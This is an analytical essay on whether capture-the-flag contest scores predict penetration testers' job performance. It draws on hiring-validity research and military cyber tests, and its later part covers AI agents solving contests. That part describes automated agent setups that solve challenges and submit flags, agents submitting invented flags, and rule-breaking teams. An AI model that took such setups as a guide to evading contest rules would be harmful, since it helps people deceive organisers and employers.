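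The total also doesn't measure how well the testers judged severity. They suggested a rating for each flaw, but the researchers calculated the score from the final rating. A count of the findings in the paper's appendix shows that the two ratings matched for about six in ten. When they differed, the tester had usually rated the flaw too low. One tester rated a directory that exposed details of 27,000 users as informational, but the final rating was critical.

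Silent Signal had noticed similar trouble with severity among job applicants. These ten were experienced professionals, so the weakness isn't limited to people who learned from contests. University staff also knew things about their systems that an outsider could not easily learn in ten hours.

### What the testers' self-ratings predicted

Before the test, the professionals answered questions about their education, certificates and published discoveries of vulnerabilities. They also rated their skill from 0 to 10, overall and in four areas common in CTFs: web exploitation, binary exploitation, reverse engineering and cryptography. The published list of qualifications does not include contest results.

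Self-ratings are a poor replacement for CTF scores because people differ in modesty as well as skill. Still, the paper gives them alongside each person's results, so readers can calculate how closely the two were related, though Lin and colleagues did not.

| Tester | Overall self-rating | Binary exploitation self-rating | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 8 | 8 | 111.4 |
| P2 | 8 | 4 | 90.0 |
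| P4 | 8 | 4 | 85.8 |
| P5 | 6 | 4 | 68.4 |
| P3 | 6 | 6 | 65.0 |
| P8 | 7 | 4 | 53.0 |
| P9 | 8 | 3 | 48.0 |
| P10 | 7 | 5 | 39.0 |
| P6 | 6 | 5 | 26.4 |
| P7 | 6 | 6 | 25.4 |

The average overall self-rating is 7 and the average total score is 61.24. Multiplying the testers' distances from the two averages gives a total of 150, and the squared distances add up to 8 for the self-ratings and 7,248 for the scores. The correlation is therefore

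r = 150 ÷ √(8 × 7,248) = 0.62

If that figure held for testers in general, asking people how good they are would be a remarkably useful hiring method. But a correlation from ten people is very uncertain. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty is to convert r to a number z, whose margin of error is easier to calculate:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)) = 0.73

The 95% margin of error for z is 1.96 ÷ √(10 − 3), or 0.74. Converting z ± 0.74 back into correlations gives an interval from about −0.01 to 0.90, so the data are compatible with anything from no relationship to a very close one. If the same correlation had come from 132 people, the number in the Tularosa study, the interval would have been about 0.51 to 0.72.

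Binary exploitation is a better test of the dispute because it is one of the main subjects of difficult CTFs. The testers' self-ratings in that area had a correlation of 0.25 with their total scores (interval −0.45 to 0.76) and −0.04 with their severity points alone. In this small group, testers who rated themselves higher in binary exploitation did not tend to find more serious problems for the client.

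Even the 0.25 correlation for binary exploitation skill depends on one participant, P1, who gave themselves the highest rating, an 8, and also won. Without P1, that correlation becomes −0.42, while the correlation for overall skill falls only slightly, to 0.54. P1 had also done a lot of research on the network from outside before receiving the machine the others used, so part of the winning margin came from a head start.

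Web exploitation had the highest of the five correlations, 0.71, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.92. Web skills plausibly helped because the network had many websites and web-based control panels. But picking out the highest of five correlations is likely to exaggerate the relationship, and the data come from only ten people who spent about ten hours on one network.

Recruitment adds to the uncertainty, because the notice, Trinity's *Calling for top cyber talent*, asked for cybersecurity experts. All the testers rated their own overall skill between 6 and 8, so the results provide little evidence of how self-ratings would work among ordinary job applicants, some of whom would be much weaker.

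Published discoveries are harder to exaggerate than self-ratings, and strong CTF players sometimes go on to make them. Four of the ten testers had found critical flaws in software with at least 500,000 users. They averaged 78.4 points, compared with 49.8 for the other six. Without P1, the remaining three average 67.4, which narrows the gap from 28.6 points to 17.6. One of those three runs a penetration-testing firm and came seventh.

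## What similar tests predict in other jobs, and what a decisive study would need

Psychologists have compared hiring tests with later job performance since the early 1900s. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for CTFs, but the results for other tests give a rough idea of how well a CTF score could predict a security tester's job performance.

### Hiring tests in other occupations

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of this research. The typical study had covered only 40 to 70 employees, so results for the same test and the same job varied widely by chance. For decades psychologists thought the variation came from subtle differences between workplaces that made a test useful in one and useless in another. Schmidt and Hunter used meta-analyses, which combine many studies, to estimate how well 19 hiring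 methods predict job performance.

In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues lowered most of those estimates. In a 2023 follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, they urged employers to consider how much validity varies between settings as well as its average. The table's last column shows the range that covers the middle 80% of settings.

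| Hiring method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Range across settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Work-sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.21 |

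In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same planned questions and the interviewers score the answers by fixed rules.

The figure for cognitive ability shows how the older estimates came to be so high. The studies behind it had found an average correlation of 0.28 between test scores and supervisors' ratings. But supervisors often disagree about the same worker, and this noise hides part of any real relationship. Two supervisors' ratings have a correlation of about 0.60, so researchers divide by the square root of that number:

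0.28 ÷ √0.60 = 0.36

The researchers then raised the result by another 42%, to 0.51, to allow for range restriction. Sackett and colleagues accepted the first correction but not the second. Most of the studies had tested people who already had the job and whose employers had chosen them by other means, such as interviews. Choosing people that way leaves their test scores almost as varied as those of all applicants, so there was little to correct.

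Critics replied that range restriction can matter even in studies of current employees. Sackett and colleagues agreed, but thought the necessary conditions were unusual. They also reported a newer meta-analysis of 113 studies from this century, which estimated an even lower correlation between cognitive ability and job performance, 0.23.

The estimate for work samples, by contrast, fell because better data replaced an old review. The newer figure rests on 54 studies with an average correlation of 0.26, or 0.33 after correcting for unreliable performance measures. All but one of the studies tested current employees, so there is very little evidence about work samples that candidates took before they were hired. Current employees may do well on such a test because of what they learned on the job.

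Years of experience predicted job performance remarkably poorly. This weakens the case for choosing an experienced tester over a CTF champion, as Ilia Kolochenko would. He could fairly answer that he would consider what the tester had done in those years, not just how many there were.

### What a correlation of 0.33 buys

Suppose a CTF score predicted job performance as well as the average work sample does. If both measures follow the usual bell curve, the share of people above the median on the test who are also above it on the job is

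½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

with the arcsine in radians. For r = 0.33 this comes to 61%. Out of 100 applicants in the top half of the scoreboard, 61 would turn out better than the median applicant and 39 would turn out worse. Choosing by coin toss would give 50 of each.

That sounds meagre, but the gain adds up over many hires. Schmidt and Hunter give a formula for it:

gain in output = r × spread of output × average test score of those hired

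The spread is the standard deviation, a measure of how far people typically differ from the average. Schmidt and Hunter put it at 48% of average output in managerial and professional jobs. If a firm hires the top half of applicants by score, its average recruit scores 0.80 standard deviations above the average applicant. The expected gain over hiring at random is 0.33 × 48% × 0.80, or about 13% more output. If the firm hires only the top tenth, the gain rises to about 28%.

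Nobody has measured how much penetration testers' output varies, so these percentages are only illustrative. A firm that hires dozens of testers would probably want such a test anyway, though a firm that hires only one could never tell whether the test had helped.

### Whether a CTF counts as a work sample

There is some case for applying the 0.33 figure to CTFs, because players break into systems rather than answer questions about breaking into them. Sackett and colleagues found that methods designed for a specific job tend to predict performance better than measures of general traits such as personality. Assessment centres, which put candidates for management jobs through simulated tasks, also scored 0.33. A hard binary exploitation challenge is at least as close to an exploit writer's work as these simulations are to a manager's.

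However, designers of a proper work sample first analyse the job and then choose tasks that represent it, whereas CTF organisers usually start with an idea for a good puzzle. Critics have pointed out that CTFs leave out parts of the job, including staying in scope and writing the report. A CTF ranking also usually belongs to a team rather than to one candidate.

Perhaps a CTF is closer to a job knowledge test, a type of test with a higher average validity, 0.40. The validity of these tests depends a good deal on whether the knowledge is relevant to the job. Sackett and colleagues drew on a meta-analysis in which 164 studies of knowledge tests had an average correlation of 0.22 with performance, before any correction. In the 59 studies whose tests covered the job in question, the average was 0.31. By the same logic, a firm hiring a web tester would probably learn more from an applicant's results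 on web challenges than from her overall score, which might depend heavily on cryptography.

A contest record might also work mainly as a sign of interest. In the Second World War, psychologists in the US Army Air Forces had great success with simple tests of what recruits happened to know, because people's knowledge reflects how they have spent their time. *Validation of the Information/Communications Technology Literacy Test* (Trippe, Jose and colleagues, 2016) compares this with the military's test of automotive knowledge, which picks out hobbyists who like working on cars. If CTFs work this way, an applicant's ranking may matter much less than the fact that she plays.

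Contests also tend to show people at their best, as did US Army tests in the 1980s in which soldiers did tasks such as fixing a broken radio while an observer ticked off each step. Sackett and colleagues call this maximum performance, because most people try hard for a short time when someone is watching. Typical performance is what people do over months, and it depends more on effort. Kolochenko's complaint that CTF players stop at the first way in is about typical performance. A contest could predict very well how a tester handles one difficult week, but poorly how she handles many similar websites over a year.

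The hiring research partly conflicts with the view that CTFs are most useful for choosing beginners. Schmidt and Hunter recommend work samples only for applicants who already know the job, and cognitive ability tests for those who don't. This distinction is less clear with CTFs, because anyone with a laptop can learn part of the job before applying.

0.33 seems a reasonable guess when the contest is hard and individual and the job consists largely of writing exploits. It is probably too high for an ordinary penetration tester with a public team ranking. Both judgements are inferences from other occupations.

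### Military tests of cyber aptitude

Armed forces have a strong reason to test for cyber aptitude because they train thousands of people who have never done the work. They also have enough recruits to check whether the tests predict anything.

The best-studied example is the US Air Force's Cyber Test, which has 29 multiple-choice questions about networks, computer operations, security and programming. *Development of a Cyber/Information Technology Knowledge Test* (Trippe, Moriarty and colleagues, 2014) compared scores on an earlier version with final grades for about 1,126 trainees in eight Air Force and Navy training courses.

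| Test | Correlation with final grade | After correction for range restriction |
|---|---|---|
| General entrance exam (verbal and maths) | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Cyber Test | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Electronics knowledge | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The Cyber Test predicted well, but an exam with no questions about computers predicted better. Adding the Cyber Test to that exam raised the correlation by 0.05 before correction and by 0.02 after it. Trippe and colleagues note that even a gain of 0.02 can be useful in a very large recruitment programme. A security testing firm that hires two people a year would gain almost nothing from it.

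The corrections are large because the military had already used the general exam to choose these trainees. The right-hand column estimates how well the tests would predict grades among all applicants.

A study that counts only the people who succeed can underestimate how well a test predicts performance. In one Navy course, 42 of 118 trainees failed. Among the 76 who graduated, Cyber Test scores had a correlation of 0.39 with average marks. When the researchers included those who failed, using their marks up to that point, the correlation rose to 0.46. A firm would have the same problem if it looked only at recruits who had stayed.

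These studies concern success in training. *Cyber Test Development* (Koch, Trippe and colleagues, 2018) describes this as what the test's designers meant it to predict. Trippe and colleagues (2016) followed 1,805 Army trainees in one computing specialty and 314 in another. In both groups, trainees with higher scores got better course grades. In the larger group, fellow trainees also rated them as better at the tasks of the job, but nobody in the study had started that job yet.

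The difference between training and work matters to the US military too. *Appropriate Use of ASVAB Scores* (DTAC, 2026), a note by the military's testing specialists on its general entrance tests, says that "validity is not a property of a test" and strongly advises against using the scores for anything beyond three approved purposes. A CTF could likewise be a valid way to choose people for a course on exploitation but a poor way to choose a consultant.

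*Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* describes a similar effort by Sweden's armed forces. In it, 62 conscripts took a three-hour test of computer knowledge and reasoning, and 27 of those selected finished a year's training. Sweden's general ability test explained 20% of the variation in their course scores, after adjustment for range restriction. Adding the cyber test raised this to 34%. This improvement is much bigger than the American one, but 27 people are too few to show whether the difference is real.

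The University of Maryland's Cyber Aptitude and Talent Assessment (CATA) measures thinking skills instead of computer knowledge. Its proposed tasks, listed in Waage and Morris's *Cyber Aptitude Assessment* (2015), include remembering shapes, working out hidden rules and deciding how far to inflate a balloon that might burst. Its designers wanted to predict results in difficult cyber courses. UM Ventures' *Cyber Aptitude and Talent Assessment* describes a version for choosing candidates for Air Force cyber warfare training, and the University of Maryland's *Cyber Aptitude Test assesses & maps aptitude for cybersecurity roles* (2021) announced a commercial launch. But *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* (2022) reviewed such tests and found public evidence that only the Air Force's test predicted performance on cyber tasks, and that evidence consisted of course scores.

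The same review describes one study that did look at people at work. Dreibelbis (2019) compared 12 measures with superiors' ratings of 139 people in various cyber security jobs. The ratings correlated with problem-solving ability (0.29), conscientiousness (0.30) and eagerness to learn (0.32), but had no statistically significant relationship with technical knowledge.

This result gives only weak support to the argument that CTFs may not separate good security workers from mediocre ones because they reward technical knowledge. A study of 139 people would miss a true correlation of 0.15 more often than not. The workers also had different jobs, so no single knowledge test could have suited them all, and employers had presumably turned away the people who knew least. Supporters of CTFs can also cite problem-solving, which the contests require a lot of.

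Waage and Morris did propose using a small CTF to help select soldiers, as part of a five-day course that also included interviews and building tasks. Instructors would watch how tired candidates worked together and coped with failure, which a scoreboard would not record.

### How hiring hides a real relationship

A firm that wants to check its own hiring might compare its testers' old CTF scores with their performance reviews. If it hired them partly for those scores, range restriction will weaken the correlation.

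Let u be the spread of scores among the people hired, divided by the spread among all applicants. A true correlation r then shrinks to

r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.40 and the people hired vary half as much as the applicants, so u is 0.5. The firm would see

0.20 ÷ √(1 − 0.16 + 0.04) = 0.213

The spread of scores narrows by about this much when a firm hires the top 30% of applicants strictly by score. Schmidt and Hunter put typical hiring rates between 30% and 70%, so such a firm is at the selective end of the typical range.

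The smaller correlation is much harder to detect. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means a four-in-five chance of finding a relationship that really exists. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of people they need is about

(2.80 ÷ z)² + 3

where z is the converted correlation that gave the margins of error for the ten university testers. For a correlation of 0.40, z is 0.4236 and the study needs 47 people. For 0.213, z is 0.2165 and it needs 171. If the firm relies on one supervisor's ratings, with a reliability of 0.60, the correlation drops again to about 0.165 and the study needs roughly 285.

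The best places to study CTFs may be firms that ignored them when hiring, because their employees' CTF scores should still vary widely. Sackett and colleagues calculated that hiring on some other basis leaves at least 90% of the original spread in test scores, unless that basis is closely related to the test or the firm rejects nearly everyone. With u at 0.9, the same formula reduces a correlation of 0.40 only to about 0.37.

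Hiring can also make contest scores look useless, or even harmful, among a firm's staff when they would have helped it choose among all its applicants. Suppose a firm hires weak CTF players only if they have done impressive work elsewhere, but hires champions who have little else to show. Its weak players will then be unusually good at the rest of the job. This may explain some of what Kolochenko saw, if employers had hired CTF players on their contest records alone.

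### Why testers' work is hard to score

The formulas require a measure of a tester's performance. Supervisors' ratings are the usual choice, but they are less consistent for complex jobs like penetration testing. Sackett and colleagues cite research in which two supervisors' ratings had a correlation of only 0.48 for complex jobs, compared with 0.60 for simple ones.

Ducoste and colleagues interviewed 18 student teams at the Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition to look for better measures of success. They found no agreed and complete list of what counts as success in such a contest. They took six measures from the literature on professional penetration testing: methods, information gathering, generating attacks, the number of findings, the quality of findings, and reporting. The students added four more: the team's skills, its surroundings, its expectations beforehand, and how well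 its members got on.

Most of these don't produce a number that can be compared with a CTF score. Good relationships may help a team test well, but they aren't a measure of how well it tests. The number of findings, which 12 of the 18 teams mentioned, is easy to measure, but it rewards a tester who lists 30 trivial faults over one who finds the single flaw that could ruin the client.

All 18 teams mentioned quality, but they mostly called a finding good when it led them to further findings. In the professional literature, quality means the risk to the client. The two definitions often agree, since a password that opens ten machines is useful to the attacker and dangerous for the owner. They differ when a flaw exposes medical records but doesn't lead to further findings. Contest players would probably find the attacker's definition natural, and a study that used it would overrate them.

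Ducoste and colleagues did not analyse the technical logs, so they had no independent check on the students' accounts. They suggested that researchers analyse the logs next and look for links between particular skills and the number of findings.

Even a perfect log would record only the flaws a tester found, and she can miss many. Most of the flaws that the ten professionals found on the university network appeared in only one or two of their reports.

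### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could avoid this problem by setting up a mock client's network, planting 20 flaws in it and paying every participant to test it for a week. If a tester reports 15 flaws, of which 12 are real and 3 don't exist, she has found 60% of the flaws and 80% of her findings are correct. Reviewers would also check any unplanned flaws that participants report and add the real ones to the total.

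If the test network is too much like a CTF, the study would only show that people who do well in one CTF do well in another. To avoid this, the researchers could copy flaws from old client reports in their usual proportions, so that reused passwords greatly outnumber flaws that require clever exploits. They would leave some systems secure, include a service that crashes if tested carelessly, and put a tempting machine just outside the agreed scope. The network would have no flags, and a panel of clients would assign points to each flaw before the test began, according to the harm it could do.

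The researchers would need to get each participant's CTF score before any hiring decision and keep it from the employer. When the US Employment Service was checking its General Aptitude Test Battery, it tested some job applicants without giving employers the results. The CTF scores should come from a single supervised contest that everyone takes individually, including applicants who have never played, rather than from public team rankings.

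Range restriction would remain a problem if only successful applicants tested the network. Paying all the applicants to test it would remove most of the problem. It would also show how well those the firm would normally reject perform, which neither Matasano nor Silent Signal found out.

Experienced reviewers would then mark the reports without knowing who wrote them or how the writer had done in the contest. Each report needs at least two reviewers. If one reviewer's marks have a reliability of 0.60, the average of two has a reliability of

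2 × 0.60 ÷ (1 + 0.60) = 0.75

The report should be scored separately from the flaws found. If CTF scores predict the flaws found but not the quality of the report, contests capture part of the job, as supporters say, but miss another part, as critics say. If the scores predict both, that would support Thomas Ptacek's claim that the two go together.

A week on a purpose-built network still shows people at their best, so the researchers should follow up with those who get the job after a year. They should collect supervisors' ratings and have reviewers grade a sample of real client reports with the names removed. This follow-up would again cover only successful applicants, so it would need more people to reach a firm answer.

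Employers also need to know whether a CTF score adds anything to what they already use. Researchers would give each applicant a structured interview, record their certificates, and test whether adding the contest score improves predictions. Suppose the interview has a validity of 0.42, the contest has a validity of 0.33, and the two correlate at 0.30. Combining them would give a validity of 0.47, a modest gain over the interview alone. Detecting that gain with 80% power would take about 135 people, even with a perfect measure of performance. If certificates measure some of the same skills as contests, the gain would be smaller and the study would need more people.

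The claim that CTFs help mainly in choosing beginners is the hardest to test, because it requires comparing two correlations. If the true correlations were 0.40 for beginners and 0.10 for experienced testers, the study would need about 154 people in each group, or 308 in total. Silent Signal hired 14 testers in nine years, and at that rate it would take almost two centuries to hire enough people. Several large firms could run the study together, as could a government that already tests thousands of applicants.

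A smaller study would still be worth running. Paying 47 applicants $2,000 each, which is what Lin and colleagues paid their professionals for about ten hours, would cost $94,000. A day or two on a network built for the study would give a less reliable score than a full week. But if CTF scores correlate at about 0.40 with the score from the shorter test, 47 people would probably be enough to detect the correlation.

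## Whether a scoreboard still measures a person now that AI agents play

An employer who reads a CTF record usually assumes that the applicant, or at least a teammate, found the flags. Players could always copy solutions or get help, but getting help with a new challenge used to require knowing someone who could solve it. Since late 2025, players have been able to hand most challenges in an ordinary online contest to an AI agent.

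### How an agent enters a contest

Many contests run on CTFd, a platform that lists the challenges and checks the flags. During the 2026 contest at BSidesSF, a San Francisco security conference, Include Security's tester had an AI model write a script that copied each challenge from CTFd into its own folder. The tester then started Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in each folder on a machine with standard hacking tools installed, and gave it a one-line prompt to solve the challenge and track its progress. With this setup, the agent solved almost every challenge on a $100-a-month subscription.

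It was not enough for a place in the top ten. The leading teams' software monitored the site for new challenges, started several agents on each one and submitted any flag that appeared in their output. The winning team ran different AI models side by side. When one agent got stuck, another model sent it useful discoveries from the other agents.

CTF players work on their own machines, so the contest site receives only a flag and the time it arrived. *The Death of the CTF*, an analysis of solving times on Hack The Box, contrasts this with online chess, where the site records every move and can search the record for signs of a computer's help. A CTF flag looks the same whether the player or an AI agent found it.

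### Six years of picoCTF results

The best data on how scores have changed come from CyLab, the Carnegie Mellon institute that runs picoCTF. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares picoCTF contests from 2021 to 2026. The 2026 contest drew 14,286 people in 2,978 teams.

| Year | Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6–50 | Points between 1st and 50th place | Teams that finished everything within 24 hours |
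|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 | 0% |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 | 4% |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 | 6% |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 | 0% |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 | 18% |

In 2026 the top 50 picoCTF teams all solved every challenge, so the point gap among them was zero. The gap had once been 5,150 points, but most of the drop happened between 2021 and 2022, before AI tools were widely available. Kearns and colleagues note that picoCTF used a larger set of challenges in 2022, so that year's gap isn't directly comparable. The drop from 1,500 points in 2025 to zero in 2026 is a clearer change.

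Solving also got much faster. The median time before any team solved a hard challenge fell to 5 minutes in 2026, from about 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025 and as long as 340 minutes in earlier years. That figure describes only the fastest team on each challenge, but ordinary players also did better in 2026. Nearly half of active first-time players solved at least one hard challenge, compared with 20–26% in most earlier years. Among teams from American middle and high schools, the share rose from roughly one in five to one in two in a single year.

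Kearns and colleagues think AI is the most plausible main cause, and they consider three others. Easier challenges could have had the same effect, but they say the 2026 set was as complex as before and used similar kinds of vulnerability. This is the organisers' judgement, which they didn't check by giving the challenges to a group without AI. Leaked flags usually produce a late burst of solves among weaker teams, but in 2026 the fast solves began as soon as the contest opened, and the best teams tied.

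The remaining possibility is that stronger people entered. Kearns and colleagues argue against this because everyone's results would then have risen, but returning players made less progress than before. Before AI tools were common, 84% of 800 returning players improved their percentile (the share of the field they beat), compared with 41% of 3,824 who returned after 2023.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because a returning player can double her score and still drop in percentile if the newcomers are better. An influx of strong newcomers would therefore produce the same pattern. The 84% also comes entirely from people who played in 2021 and again in 2022, which had the larger challenge set. Kearns and colleagues suggest that some later players may have relied on AI and learned less, but acknowledge that they can't confirm this from the data.

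AI is still by far the most likely explanation for the jump in 2026, because it is hard to see how else American school teams could have improved so much in a year. But picoCTF doesn't record which tools people use on their own computers, so the evidence is mostly the jump's timing and size. Some direct evidence also comes from players who contested their disqualification. Their agents had found fake flags on websites that claimed to list the answers, and had submitted them without anyone checking.

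### What a tie leaves to measure

If 50 teams have the same score, that score can't predict which of them would do the best work. Scores don't vary among them, so there is no correlation to calculate. The contest can still separate them from lower-scoring teams.

Organisers break ties by time. Speed might be informative if people solved the challenges, but when two teams have agents that can solve everything, it depends heavily on how many agents each team can afford to run. CTFtime's placement bonus then magnifies small differences in time. Suppose 16 teams solve every challenge in a contest with a weight of 25. The fastest gets 25 × (1 + 1) = 50 rating points and the slowest gets 25 × (1 + 1/16) ≈ 26.6.

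Agents can also make scores less informative when nobody ties. Suppose scores used to depend only on the players' skill, and now depend partly on an AI set-up that has nothing to do with how well they would do the job. The correlation with job performance then becomes

new r = old r × √(share of the variation in scores that comes from skill)

If the correlation between scores and job performance was 0.33, the average for work-sample tests, and players' own skill now accounts for a quarter of the variation in scores, the correlation is now about 0.17. Out of 100 applicants in the top half of the scoreboard, about 55 would do better on the job than the median applicant, compared with 61 before. Nobody has measured how much of the variation skill actually accounts for, and it must differ a lot between contests. The drop would be smaller if people who are good at setting up agents also make better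 testers.

### The argument over open contests

kabir.au, the former top-level competitor, argues that open online contests have become "pay-to-win". Agents got good enough to solve almost every medium challenge, he says, and teams that refused to use them were playing a slower version of the game. He accepts that players have always used tools. His objection is to a tool that does the reasoning and leaves the player to copy the flag. Chess players train with computers too, he points out, but may not consult them during a match.

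BSidesSF illustrates his point. In 2025 only the winning team came close to solving everything, while 16 teams did it in 2026. Include Security's tester, who came fifth in 2025 playing alone, estimated that the same approach without AI would have placed about 75th in 2026. That is a guess, but an employer comparing two such results would see a steep decline in someone whose ability had probably not changed.

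Hack The Box, which sells training and runs contests, interprets its own data more optimistically. Its report *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* covers the company's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, a contest for businesses' security teams. Of the top 25 teams, 17 had registered an account for an AI agent, compared with 16 of the next 75. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Haris Pylarinos, as saying that AI appears most often alongside some of the strongest practitioners, "not instead of them".

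If he is right, a high ranking still indicates capable people, whether or not they had help. The agent accounts also earned only 4.6% of all points awarded. But that figure excludes points from anyone who ran an agent and submitted its flags from an ordinary account. Hack The Box acknowledges that its data don't show whether agents made teams better or better teams were more likely to use them.

Hack The Box also cites a contest from November 2025 in which teams with AI and teams without it attempted the same 36 challenges. The best human team solved all 36, and the best AI team solved 32. Across all active teams, those with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of those without, but among the top 5% the ratio was only 1.69.

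This is good news for experts' job security, but less so for people who use the scores. Suppose the top teams without AI solve four times as many challenges as the average team without it. If AI multiplies the top teams' solves by 1.69 and the average team's by 3.2, the ratio would shrink to about 2.1. The top teams would still lead, but luck could more easily change the order. The teams that used AI may also have differed from those that didn't in other ways.

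The hardest contests still measure human skill better than easier ones do. According to Include Security, agents can't solve most of the challenges at DEF CON or hxp, and the hard challenges still decide who wins because they are worth the most points. Codegate, a major South Korean contest, let an AI entrant into its final for the first time in July 2026, and it came 18th in the general division (유, 2026, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*). But according to kabir.au, very few people play in such finals, and they usually qualify through easier rounds, where agents do better. A strong result at DEF CON may still be good evidence of a person's skill, but hardly any applicants have one.

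Employers have said less than players about whether they now read contest records differently. At the end of October 2026, the testing firm TrustedSec released *Three Flags and a Funeral*, a podcast episode with two of its staff who run and play CTFs. The episode still treated it as an open question whether AI is the end of these contests or their next stage.

### Directing agents as a skill

Some people think the scoreboard now measures a newer skill that employers should want. *The Death of the CTF* gives the example of a candidate ranked in Hack The Box's top 100. In 2020, that rank almost certainly meant the candidate was very good at breaking into machines by hand. In 2026, it might instead mean that she built an excellent system of agents and saved her own effort for the creative steps. Either skill would be useful to an employer, but a firm that wants the manual skill has to test for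 it separately.

Some organisers have started to test the newer skill deliberately. iCTF (2026), a long-running university contest, gave its high school teams 39 challenges, 16 of which concerned AI agents. According to 안 (2026), in *과기정통부, 2026 AI 해킹방어대회 시상식 개최*, a South Korean government contest drew 260 teams, and the 40 finalists had to build agents that solved security tasks on their own. The finalists used four Korean AI models, which presumably limited how much of an advantage they could buy.

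An ordinary CTF is a poor test of this skill. kabir.au says that most of the software for running agents in contests is free or easy to produce with AI. The BSidesSF contest supports this, since a one-line prompt solved nearly every challenge and the winning team published its system for anyone to use.

A tester who uses agents at work also has to notice when the agents report flaws that don't exist. The picoCTF players whose agents submitted fake flags failed to catch this kind of error. But an employer who looks at a final scoreboard sees only the flags a team got right, and usually can't see its wrong answers.

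### Dating a contest result

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so AI doesn't change how to interpret contest results from before 2023. It is harder to say when AI began to change what later results mean.

*The Death of the CTF* compares 423 Hack The Box machines released between March 2017 and October 2025. It uses the time the first player took to gain full control of each one. After ChatGPT's launch, the median time was 47% lower for easy machines, 32% lower for medium ones, 27% lower for hard ones and 67% lower for the hardest. But times fell by about 16% a year over the whole period, and the machines in the later group came out about 4.3 years after those in the earlier group, on average. A steady decline at that rate would by itself have cut times by

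1 − 0.84^4.3 = 53%

So the figures don't show a sharp break at the end of 2022. The top picoCTF teams' results also show no clear effect of AI until 2026.

Results from 2023 to the autumn of 2025 seem to fall in between. AI could already solve many easy and some medium challenges, and at BSidesSF in 2025 almost half the players in the room seemed to have ChatGPT open. But AI couldn't solve the hard challenges that decided the top places, so a high finish from those years probably still reflects the players' own ability. To judge a result from a later open online contest, an employer needs to know its rules on AI and whether anybody enforced them.

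This affects beginners most, because someone who started playing in 2026 has only recent results. Contest records were supposed to be most useful for choosing among beginners.

### Banning AI online

RITSEC CTF, a university contest, banned players from using AI to solve challenges in 2026. *ritsec 2026* (2026), by the person in charge of the challenges, describes how the organisers tried hard to enforce the ban. Some challenges would take a competent person 20 or 30 minutes but an AI model almost no time, so a very fast solve was a reason to look closer. The clearest sign of AI use was an invented flag, because a model that can't solve a challenge often guesses a flag that fits the theme, and careless players submit it.

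The organisers disqualified just over 100 of about 800 teams, and they believe they would have caught many more if they had been able to check below the top of the scoreboard. Of the 50 highest-rated teams on CTFtime, 36 took part, and all but 8 of those were disqualified. Two of the disqualified teams appeared to belong to staff of the AI companies Anthropic and Z.ai.

Some teams learned during their appeals that a member had used AI and lied to teammates about it. So an applicant can be honest about her own play and still have a record that an agent helped build. The organisers also made at least one mistake, since one of about 20 appeals succeeded.

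At BYUCTF, another university contest, the organisers had to ban 65 teams to get a top ten they trusted, and the final scoreboard came out days late. *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (2026) reports that not all the bans were for AI use, which was often hard to prove. Many teams had registered twice to get around a limit on guesses. Volunteers running a weekend contest can't easily investigate dozens of teams, and an employer can't know how thoroughly they tried to.

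### Playing in the same room

In-person contests make it easier to see who is doing the work. At the 2026 LakeCTF final, held at the Swiss university EPFL, 80 players spent eight hours on about 20 challenges without AI. The winners scored 1,843 points and the tenth team 657 (EPFL, 2026). One of the founders said the ban on AI had let everyone really see the differences in skill and preparation between teams.

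LakeCTF's scores spread out, unlike picoCTF's, but a wide spread doesn't prove that a contest measures the right skills. Players earned some LakeCTF flags by playing Mortal Kombat and by fishing a plastic duck out of a paddling pool with string.

Even this ban depends partly on trust. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* says nobody can fully enforce it, because players bring their own computers and could run a model on them. The organisers chose a total ban because they thought a partial one, such as allowing only free models, would stop working as those models improved.

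The main drawback of in-person finals is scale. A final for 80 people can't replace a contest for 14,000, and players have to be able to travel. Conditions can also vary within one competition. New York University's CSAW CTF begins with an online qualifier in September. Its November finals are in person for the US and Canada and for the Middle East and North Africa, but online for Europe, India and Mexico. An employer who sees "CSAW finalist" on a résumé would need to ask which final the candidate played in.

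### Changing the format

Debono (2026), in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, blames the jeopardy format. A team either solves a challenge or doesn't, so once agents can solve nearly all of them, little is left to compare between teams. His employer, the security firm OtterSec, has become more selective about sponsoring jeopardy contests and has set aside $100,000 for events that try other formats.

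Attack-defence contests are an obvious alternative, since there is always an opponent to outdo. Debono thinks they are an improvement but sees serious faults. A team needs several people to be competitive, and preparation or tricks with the rules can matter more than finding security flaws. Some teams already had tools that automatically copied other teams' attacks, and AI makes this easier.

He built a challenge around a shooting game. Teams worked out how the game communicated with its server, then wrote cheats and bots to beat one another. He says the ranking reflected each team's effort well, but he doesn't yet know how to achieve the same for web hacking, cryptography or binary exploitation.

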